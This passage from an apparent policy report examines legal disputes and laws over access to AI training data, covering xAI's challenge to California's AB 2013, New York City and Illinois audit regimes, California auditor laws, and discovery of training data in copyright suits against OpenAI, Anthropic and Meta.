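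xAI's case is most persuasive where it combines secrecy with uncertainty. The state will not say how much detail is enough, and a company that guesses too low risks a lawsuit. One that guesses too high gives its discoveries to every competitor and can never take them back. AB 2013 has no procedure for marking anything confidential. It also reaches back to systems released before it existed, which Sokhansanj thinks could strengthen the property claim.

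xAI can cite a precedent that undermines LASST's comparison with food labels. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeal court in Boston ruled for tobacco companies against a Massachusetts law that required them to report each brand's ingredients to the state, which could then publish them. That ruling does not bind the Ninth Circuit, and a full list of ingredients is far more specific than a high-level summary, but it shows that judges do not always treat ingredients as harmless facts.

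The best reply is that xAI has not shown the court any secret that the law would expose. It could have asked to describe one under seal, as companies in trade-secret cases often do. Its argument about expectations is also weaker for recent models. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, after the governor signed the law in September 2024, so xAI knew of the duty while it was developing them. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court was willing to find a taking only for data the company submitted while a statute promised confidentiality.

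xAI is on firmer ground in saying that rivals can make more use of the details than ordinary consumers can. But researchers and journalists have the expertise to interpret them as well, and can pass on what they find. The law also binds xAI's competitors, so xAI would learn about their sources too, though the company with the best undiscovered data would lose the most.

### Publishing a secret and showing it to an auditor

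Most of xAI's property argument depends on information being made public. A trade secret remains secret if its owner shows it to someone who must keep it confidential. xAI itself cites an example of this kind of access, a protective order from a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, to prove that training data is valuable. Courts issue such orders so that the other side can examine the data, so they have treated secrecy as a reason to control inspection rather than refuse it.

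Lawmakers can do the same. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53, California's law on the safety of advanced AI models, lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Illinois has confidentiality terms for auditors. A developer may redact details that outsiders need, but an auditor who can read the unredacted version could at least report whether the deletions were justified.

Confidentiality does not remove every constitutional objection. xAI relies heavily on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that let union organisers enter farms. A developer could compare independent auditors to those organisers, since both are private outsiders allowed onto company property by the state. But the Court also said that government health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. An inspection law would therefore be legally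 safer if auditors acted on behalf of a regulator and checked for specific harms.

### What the Ninth Circuit's ruling could change

The court could decide the appeal narrowly or set rules for all disclosure laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free speech ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, while a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI also sued over Colorado's AI law in April 2026.

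| Possible ruling | Effect on AB 2013 | Likely effect on laws that require inspection |
|---|---|---|
| xAI loses because its claims are too general | Stays in force, and xAI can return with evidence | Almost none |
| xAI loses under the lenient speech test | Becomes hard to attack as compelled speech | States can more safely demand documentation and answers |
| xAI loses under intermediate scrutiny | Stays in force, but its level of detail remains open to challenge | States need evidence that each demand is necessary |
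| xAI wins under strict scrutiny | California cannot enforce it against xAI for now | Duties to write or explain are at risk |
| xAI wins on trade secrets | The same | Confidential inspection survives more easily than publication |
| xAI wins on vagueness | The same, though lawmakers could define the terms | Laws must specify which data and records they cover |

The compelled-speech argument is weaker against a right to inspect than against a duty to publish, because an inspector reads files that already exist. But auditors also need someone to explain what a column in a dataset means, why a filter's threshold changed and where the rejected documents went. If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to all compelled statements of fact, a developer could let auditors read its files but refuse to answer their questions on First Amendment grounds.

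## Audits required by law: New York City and Illinois

New York City and Illinois require some companies to hire an independent auditor, whereas California's AB 2013 makes developers describe their training data but assigns nobody to check the description. New York City's Local Law 144 has covered hiring tools since July 2023, but it gives auditors no right to see a tool's training data. An Illinois law will cover the largest AI developers from 2028. It entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which might include training data, though the audit rules don't mention it.

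### What a bias audit measures

Under Local Law 144, employers and employment agencies in New York City may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor works from what the city's rules call "historical data", which Cen and Alur explain is data from the employer's use of the tool or, in some circumstances, from use by others. It shows how the tool treated past applicants of each sex and each race or ethnicity, but it is not the data the vendor used to build the tool.

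The auditor uses these records to calculate "impact ratios". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scored above the median.

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, 25% divided by 50%, or 0.5. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

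The ratio also depends on whose applicants the auditor counts, because the city lets a vendor pool data from several employers. Suppose a second employer uses the same tool for a different job, where it favours women.

| Data in the audit | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50, for women |
| Second employer | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50, for men |
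| Both together | 70 of 200 | 65 of 200 | 0.93, for women |

Each employer's own figures would suggest a serious problem, but the pooled figures look fine. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because its official example appears to merge all the data, which obscures differences between jobs and even between employers.

Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Many applicants had not stated their sex or race, and the researchers showed that the missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. For example, a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex and all were women, the true ratio would be 0.70.

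A low ratio, even an accurate one, could come from skewed training data, the way the vendor turned predictions into scores, or differences between the applicants. To separate these causes, an auditor would need the vendor's data and design records. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, reports that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to them. Most employers lease their tools, and the city has no regulatory power over vendors based elsewhere, so lawmakers placed the audit duty on employers.

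### Missing reports and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted a report.

The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing report proves neither that an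 employer broke the law nor that it has no tool.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Those clients may have sensibly calculated that publishing was the greater risk. A poor ratio could be used as evidence in a discrimination suit, while the penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 a year. Shen and colleagues expect some AI developers to make the same calculation about their training data.

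*Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Gerchick and colleagues, auditors described difficulty obtaining even the data their calculations needed, and they worried that the law's loose terms let others pick favourable data. Cen and Alur attribute part of the problem to the city's rules, which leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. If a client refuses a request, the auditor has no rule to cite.

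The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, largely by responding to complaints. But applicants seldom know that a tool has screened them, so they have little reason to complain. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

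DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews. A newsletter from the comptroller, reproduced on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department struggled most when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised improvements.

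### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, places the audit duty on developers themselves. It is the first US law to require audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The duty applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the thresholds, whichever is later. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under it.

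Each year, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Bias, copyright and privacy fall outside this definition, so an auditor could not use the Act to look for pirated books in training data.

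The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting specialists in the safety of advanced models. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because accountants may lack the technical knowledge and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence.

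The Act does not bar auditors from selling other services to the developer or taking a job there afterwards, and it does not limit how long one firm may audit the same company. The EU's Digital Services Act restricts other services and long engagements. It is also unclear whether free use of a developer's models, which OpenAI gave METR, would count as a financial interest.

Section 10(d) gives the auditor access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer may impose security rules, including requiring the auditor to read material on the developer's premises and restricting note-taking, copying and removal. These rules address the usual objection that disclosure would expose trade secrets.

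However, a strict version of these rules could make a dataset almost impossible to examine. An auditor can read a policy document in a locked room and remember what matters, but auditing trillions of tokens requires software, computing power and some record of the results. The Act provides for access to "materials" but mentions none of these. An auditor could argue that access must include a means of searching the data, but it would be better to settle this in the contract.

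### A claim about filtered weapons text

Suppose a developer states in its published framework that it removed weapons-related text before training to make its model less able to help people make biological weapons. An auditor asks for the filter's code and thresholds, its error rates, and samples of text from before and after filtering. The developer offers a two-page memo describing the process.

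The auditor has a good case for seeing more than the memo:

- Section 10(a) requires the developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework as well as write it. A memo only repeats the claim that the auditor has to check.
- Section 10(f) forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. This duty is in the same section, so the audit covers it. "We removed weapons-related text" could be misleading if the filter missed half of it.
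- The same provision excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. To judge that, the auditor needs to know what the company's own tests had shown when it made the statement.
- The Act's list of materials begins "including, but not limited to", so the auditor's right extends beyond documents that the developer publishes.
- Lawmakers allowed on-site review and bans on copying. Such strict precautions would make little sense if auditors could see only memos.

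The developer can also find support in the text. The audit concerns compliance with Section 10, which does not require anyone to filter training data or reach a particular error rate. The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. Both tasks suggest a review of procedures rather than a scientific test of a classifier. The only materials lawmakers named were unredacted versions of published documents, whereas EU lawmakers named training datasets for high-risk systems.

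Section 10(a) calls for the framework to describe safeguards based on the developer's assessments of whether a model has dangerous capabilities. A company could argue that its data filter is not one of those safeguards, because it filters the data before the model exists. The auditor could answer that the company may have based the filter on tests of an earlier model. In any case, once the company has put the filter in its framework, it has to comply with what it wrote.

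The phrase "reasonably necessary" matters most because its meaning depends on what other evidence exists. A company with careful test results for the filter can argue that the auditor doesn't need the text. If the company has no such results, the auditor has a much stronger claim to test the filter on real documents.

| Request | Argument for access | Argument against | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
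| Memo describing the filter | It explains a safeguard in the framework | None of any weight | Access |
| Code, classifier and thresholds | They show whether the safeguard exists as described | The audit concerns procedures | Probably access, on site |
| Error rates | They show whether the public claim was misleading | The Act does not require the developer to measure them | Access to existing results, but perhaps no right to new tests |
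| Samples from before and after | They show whether the developer used the filter | Logs and test results may be enough | Open, and stronger if other records are missing |
| Whole dataset | Only a full search can find rare failures | The auditor can check the claim with less | Probably no access |

The auditor's reading seems better for the filter and any existing test results, because the Act would add little verification if a company could satisfy its auditor by describing its own conduct again. But the text does not settle the question, and no court has interpreted it.

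An auditor might not need much of the dataset. Suppose the filter rejects one document in 1,000, and the auditor runs it on 10,000 documents drawn at random from the final training dataset. If the developer never filtered the dataset, the filter should reject about ten of them, and the chance that it rejects none is less than 0.01%. A small sample can show whether the developer used the filter, provided the sample comes from the dataset actually used to train the model.

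The auditor would learn almost nothing from the same sample about how well the filter works, because dangerous texts that slipped through may be as rare as the illegal images in LAION-5B. To measure the miss rate, the auditor needs the filter and a set of documents that experts have labelled as dangerous. If the filter catches 285 out of 300, it misses about 5%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 8%. The test documents should be new to the developer, because it might have tuned its filter to catch ones it had seen.

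An auditor needs the rejected text to measure the filter's false-alarm rate. The auditor could read a sample of it to see whether the filter had also removed vaccine research or news reports about wars, much as Dodge and colleagues did with C4. The Act does not require developers to keep the text they reject, so it may be gone by the time the auditor arrives.

### What the public and the state learn

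The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements where relevant. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

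The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This requirement improves on the private contracts that Brundage and colleagues describe. Readers could learn from the methods section whether the auditor had tested the weapons filter or only read about it.

But the developer makes the redactions, and it may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. A filter's miss rate could plausibly be redacted, since malicious users might infer from a high rate that a model contains dangerous information. The public might then learn that the auditor tested the filter without learning the result.

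State officials may not see much more. The developer sends the redacted report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and if they ask for access, the Act again allows redactions. But a different section exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected them to obtain one sometimes. The Act also exempts the auditor's notes and working papers if the state acquires them.

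The law firm Cooley warns that an audit report could guide regulators and be used as evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review how legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, applies to the audit. A developer could have its lawyers commission the tests of its filter and then claim that the results are privileged. The Act does not specify whether "all materials" includes privileged ones.

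### If the developer refuses

The Act gives an auditor no direct way to force a developer to open its files. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the Act creates no private right of action. The auditor still has several ways to respond:

1. Narrow the request. The auditor could offer to run its test documents through the filter on the developer's machines and take away only the totals.
2. Report the refusal. Access is itself a requirement of Section 10, so an auditor who concludes that the developer wrongly withheld necessary material should describe this as a material deviation. The developer would then have to publish the finding, subject to redactions.
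3. Decline to certify the results. Without the lead auditor's signature, the developer would not have a complete report.
4. Inform the Attorney General. The developer's confidentiality terms could make this risky. The Act's whistleblower rules protect employees, and they do not clearly protect an outside firm that breaks its contract.

The developer can also respond by hiring a different auditor the next year, or by replacing the current one before the report is finished. The Act does not require a company to explain why it changed auditors.

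Courts can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The listed violations include failing to have an independent audit, making a false statement about risk and failing to follow the framework, but not refusing the auditor access. The Attorney General could still seek a penalty for such a refusal by arguing that an audit without the necessary materials does not satisfy Section 10(d). European authorities have to take a similarly indirect route when a provider of a high-risk system withholds its data.

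These fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose models is at least 3%. A company publicly found to have hidden its filter from its own auditor might lose more money from departing customers than from the fine. If the Attorney General sues, the state could also demand the records through discovery, which may worry a secretive developer more than the fine.

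Developers may eventually be able to avoid the Illinois audit by following federal rules instead. The state agency can designate federal rules that are substantially equivalent, including on independent audits, and a developer that follows them counts as complying with the Act. An auditor's access would then depend on the wording of the federal rules.

### California's rules for auditors

California and New York have similar laws on advanced models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but neither imposes an equivalent audit duty. Both require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but as Latham & Watkins points out, describing its policy does not oblige a company to undergo an audit.

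On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors but do not give them anything to audit. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. They may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it does not depend on the result.

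The law explicitly does not require developers to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and stricter safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law includes neither the commission nor the standards. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the law a voluntary framework.

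One provision might still encourage developers to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that had let an auditor test its weapons filter could use the report to argue that it had taken care. If the auditor had seen only a memo, the plaintiff could use that to challenge the developer's argument.

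The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit a company's controls for complying with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit. A firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's existing rules instead.

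AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access, but each report must describe "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". If a developer provided only a memo about its filter, the auditor would have to report that limitation. The Illinois Act requires only a description of the information that the auditor did review, so readers have to infer what was missing. However, a Californian auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

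Registered auditors must also keep the documents that support their conclusions for at least ten years. A later investigator could use these to check an auditor's work even if the developer has deleted its dataset. An Illinois developer can forbid its auditor from copying or keeping anything, which may leave no record outside the company.

More states may soon choose between these approaches. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

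## Court-ordered inspection in copyright lawsuits

Authors and newspapers suing AI companies in the United States have searched the training data itself, which the Illinois law may not let an auditor do. Lawyers and experts for The New York Times and other publishers found millions of their articles in OpenAI's datasets. Evidence from other lawsuits showed that Anthropic and Meta had downloaded huge collections of pirated books. But the publishers have been in court for almost three years, and they still accuse OpenAI of hiding evidence.

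### Getting a court order

In discovery, a plaintiff can ask for anything that is relevant to the case, not legally privileged, and proportional to what the case needs. If the company refuses, the plaintiff can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order disclosure. The magistrate judge who handles discovery in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI says the side filing the motion has to show both relevance and proportionality (Wang, 2025).

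Plaintiffs in these cases can usually show easily that the training data is relevant, because their main allegation is that the company copied their work. Companies have more room to argue that inspection would be disproportionate. The law firm Sterne Kessler notes that defendants can cite the size of their datasets, but that both sides benefit from agreeing on shortcuts. The defendant avoids disclosing everything, and the plaintiff has less to search. Companies also object that their data is secret, and judges usually respond by issuing a protective order.

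### Inside the inspection room

In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors agreed on terms for inspecting the company's training data, as Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports. The authors' lawyers and experts would use an offline computer at OpenAI's San Francisco office and could not copy any training data into their notes. A magistrate judge in California adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The Times agreed on a separate protocol with OpenAI on 4 October.

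Anthropic and the authors suing it wrote a particularly detailed agreement, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code* (2025). An inspection under it works as follows:

1. Approval. Every lawyer and expert signs a confidentiality agreement. The plaintiffs name each person at least three days before that person's first visit. Visitors show photo identification and sign a log each day.
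2. Booking. After the first visit, the plaintiffs give five business days' notice. The room is normally open from nine to five on business days.
3. Finding the data. The computer has no internet connection. It holds a directory of the training data, with brief descriptions of the layout and format.
4. Searching. The computer comes with the programming language Python and common packages for analysing data and text. The plaintiffs can request other software, which they supply at their own expense five days ahead.
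5. Taking notes. Visitors may not bring phones, cameras or drives. They can type notes on a separate computer and take those notes away at the end of the day. They may record which files or items they found, but may not copy the data itself.
6. Taking extracts. The plaintiffs save the passages they need for court papers in a "Print Request" folder, with file names and line numbers. Anthropic has five business days to provide copies or object. If the two sides cannot agree, the judge decides.

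Anthropic may watch the inspection room from outside, but only to prevent copying, and its lawyers should not read the inspectors' notes. Microsoft's protocol with the Times, approved by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025), has similar rules but requires seven days' notice for new software.

### The Times searches OpenAI's data

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Two months later it asked OpenAI for a list of every item in its training datasets. OpenAI offered an inspection instead. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time. Wang ordered OpenAI to set up a tightly controlled environment, which she called a "sandbox".

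In a joint letter of 1 November 2024, OpenAI and the newspapers suing it, including the Times, gave competing accounts of the first three weeks of inspection. OpenAI had loaded several hundred terabytes of text and built a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, for searching it. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days searching and had found millions of the newspapers' works, but did not know how many more they had yet to find.

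If the collection was 300 terabytes and the machine could read one gigabyte a second, a single search of it all would take about three and a half days of continuous running, so interruptions could cause long delays. The newspapers counted nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI had refused some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. OpenAI replied that the newspapers' consultants had overwhelmed the file system with badly formed searches and had asked for hundreds of irrelevant tools, including software for maps and audio.

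The newspapers wanted the court to make OpenAI identify and admit which of their works it had used. OpenAI answered that the newspapers had listed nearly 20 million works, which amounted to almost 500 million separate questions. It argued that discovery rules let a company open its records as it normally keeps them and leave the searching to the other side.

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* reports that the newspapers told the court they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional. Dataconomy reports that their teams had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could not use the recovered files to trace where their articles appeared.

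OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives a different account. It says that the Times requested a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using to store results. According to OpenAI, no data was lost and the Times only had to rerun its searches.

Neither side suggests that the training data was damaged. But even by OpenAI's account, the newspapers lost days of work because they kept their results on a machine controlled by the company they were investigating.

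### What OpenAI could already search

In July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for misconduct in discovery. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company could search its training data all along. Their main evidence is testimony by OpenAI employee Vincent Monaco about Project Giraffe, an internal study of how ChatGPT reproduces copyrighted text. They say OpenAI had built tools for the project that searched the training datasets for their articles. OpenAI gave them some of the results in June 2025, nine months after telling the court that it had no efficient way to search.

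OpenAI had argued that the Giraffe tool did not do what the newspapers wanted. That may be true, since software that estimates how likely a model is to repeat an article may not be able to list every article in the dataset. But even partial results could have saved the newspapers some trips to San Francisco. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the public version of the testimony is largely redacted, so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

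In August, OpenAI accused the newspapers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case. It defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The newspapers' sanctions motion appears to be undecided. In early November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were also waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

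Much of the motion concerns users' conversations with ChatGPT, which the newspapers wanted to search for copies of their articles. The newspapers asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million. They say OpenAI then deleted more than a million of those chosen, lost another 731,402 to a processing error, and substituted others. If the missing conversations differed from the rest, the sample no longer represented the full set. Auditors who rely on samples of training data could run into the same problems.

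OpenAI objected to handing over the sample on privacy grounds. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang found that removing identifying details, together with the protective order, was enough protection. The first copy had 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and she called it "unusable". A more readable copy arrived a week before fact discovery ended.

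In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Two months later, the newspapers say, OpenAI told them that 78 million of these had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. If so, the newspapers could already have opened those files, and a clear inventory of the machine's contents would have prevented the dispute over them.

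### The deleted book datasets

The authors suing OpenAI have a different problem, because OpenAI deleted the data that interested them most. In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that gives away pirated copies. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted both in mid-2022 (Stein, 2026, *Opinion & Order*). ArcaMax reports that the datasets are believed to have held more than 100,000 books. According to the authors (Class Plaintiffs, 2025), these are the only training datasets that OpenAI says it has ever deleted.

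The authors suing OpenAI wanted to know why it had deleted the datasets. In March 2024, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had deleted them "due to their non-use". In January 2025, one of its in-house lawyers testified that lawyers had been involved in the decision. OpenAI then refused to answer further questions, citing attorney-client privilege, which covers legal advice. In June, it formally withdrew the "non-use" explanation.

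Wang privately reviewed 20 documents that OpenAI had withheld or redacted and rejected most of its privilege claims over them, according to a November 2025 letter from Class Plaintiffs. Later in November, she ruled that OpenAI had given up its privilege over communications about the deletion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog on AI copyright cases, reports that she also found the authors had not shown that those communications served a crime or fraud.

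District judge Sidney Stein overturned the main ruling in February 2026. He reasoned that "non-use" revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had not given up any protection by mentioning it. He also reasoned that denying wilful infringement did not by itself put OpenAI's beliefs about the law at issue. To keep its privilege, OpenAI had to promise not to argue that it believed its conduct was legal. Damages can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement and can fall to $200 if a good-faith defence succeeds.

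OpenAI eventually found copies of Books1 and Books2 and gave them to the authors, who say they are incomplete. The authors may therefore learn much of what the datasets contained but not why OpenAI removed them. Auditors could face the same obstacle if lawyers take part in decisions about data. One solution is to require engineers to log the factual reason for each deletion when it happens. Stein's ruling suggests that a plain statement such as "no longer used" would not be privileged.

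### What judges can do about missing evidence

Federal judges have a range of remedies when a company withholds or loses evidence.

| Remedy | When a judge can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order to compel | The company refuses a relevant and proportionate request | It must hand over the material or answer the question |
| Payment of costs | It has no good justification for its failure | It pays the other side's legal fees and expenses |
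| Ban on evidence | It disobeys an order or withholds information | It cannot rely on certain evidence |
| Facts treated as established | The same | The other side no longer has to prove them |
| Measures to repair harm | It loses electronic records it should have kept, and this harms the other side | The judge does no more than is needed to undo the harm |
| Adverse inference | It loses such records and meant to keep them out of the case | The judge or jury may assume they were unfavourable to the company |

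The newspapers have asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations and to find that ChatGPT's logs show substantial copying of their articles. They have also asked to be reimbursed for their costs, including those of the inspections.

An adverse inference is especially useful when a dataset no longer exists, but it is hard to get. The plaintiff has to show that the company probably intended to deprive the plaintiff of the evidence. A company has no duty to keep evidence until it knows, or should know, that a lawsuit may need it. OpenAI deleted the book datasets about a year before anyone sued. This gives the company a strong defence unless the authors can show that it expected a lawsuit. The authors have said they will file a separate motion about the deletion.

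The threat of a penalty can also produce evidence. Wang found that Monaco was badly prepared for his first session, in January 2026, and that OpenAI's lawyers obstructed the questioning. She ordered 3.5 more hours and warned that she might impose fines or recommend treating some of Monaco's answers as admissions, according to a press report quoted by Currier. The newspapers based their July motion largely on what he said at the second session.

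### Pirated books at Anthropic and Meta

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, discovery showed where the company had obtained millions of books. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, including about 197,000 from the Books3 dataset, at least five million from LibGen and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of printed books.

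Judge Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. But he ruled against Anthropic for keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. That ruling exposed the company to damages for each pirated book, whether or not it had trained a model on it. Its $1.5 billion settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works.

The number of works is far smaller than the number of copies, partly because many files were duplicates and partly because the settlement covered only works with a timely copyright registration. Alsup also limited the class action to books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, which came with catalogues. He excluded Books3 because its records were too poor to identify the works reliably, so authors whose books appeared only there were left out.

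In *Kadrey v. Meta*, internal messages and testimony showed that Meta had also downloaded LibGen. The company had tried to license books but gave up, and employees took the question of using LibGen to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta later downloaded more books through Anna's Archive, a site that collects and shares pirated libraries.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim two days after Alsup's decision. The authors had shown that Meta copied their books, but had not produced enough evidence that its models harmed the market for those books. He stressed that other authors with better evidence might win. He also left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them.

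Both groups of authors proved the copying, but only one group was paid. An auditor's finding that a developer used pirated books would be important, but it likewise would not settle whether the developer broke the law.

### Nine magazine issues in 17 years

In another lawsuit against Meta, a judge doubted that the company had disclosed all the magazines it trained its AI on. At a hearing in September 2026, the plaintiffs pointed out that Meta had identified only nine issues from a 17-year period. A monthly magazine publishes 204 issues in that time. The judge told Meta's lawyer that such a low number "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

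A low number does not prove that Meta hid anything. Meta might have searched for complete issues when its datasets contained separate articles, or for titles that its software had removed along with the page headers. It might also have left whole datasets out of the search. The judge had good reason for doubt, but the total alone is not enough to determine which of these happened.

The plaintiffs could test Meta's search method. Suppose they know that a pirate library that Meta downloaded contains 100 issues of their magazines. They could ask Meta to run the same search on that library. If it found only five, the method would be missing 95%, and the nine issues that Meta disclosed would suggest about 180 in its training data. This estimate assumes that the search misses the same share of issues elsewhere.

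The test would not expose a dataset that Meta never searched. To find one, the plaintiffs would need download logs, storage records or testimony from the engineers who collected the data. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* learned about LibGen largely from messages and such testimony.

### Getty's missing evidence

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Unlike the newspapers, Getty could find its works without an inspection, because Stability had used parts of the LAION-5B dataset, whose index was public.

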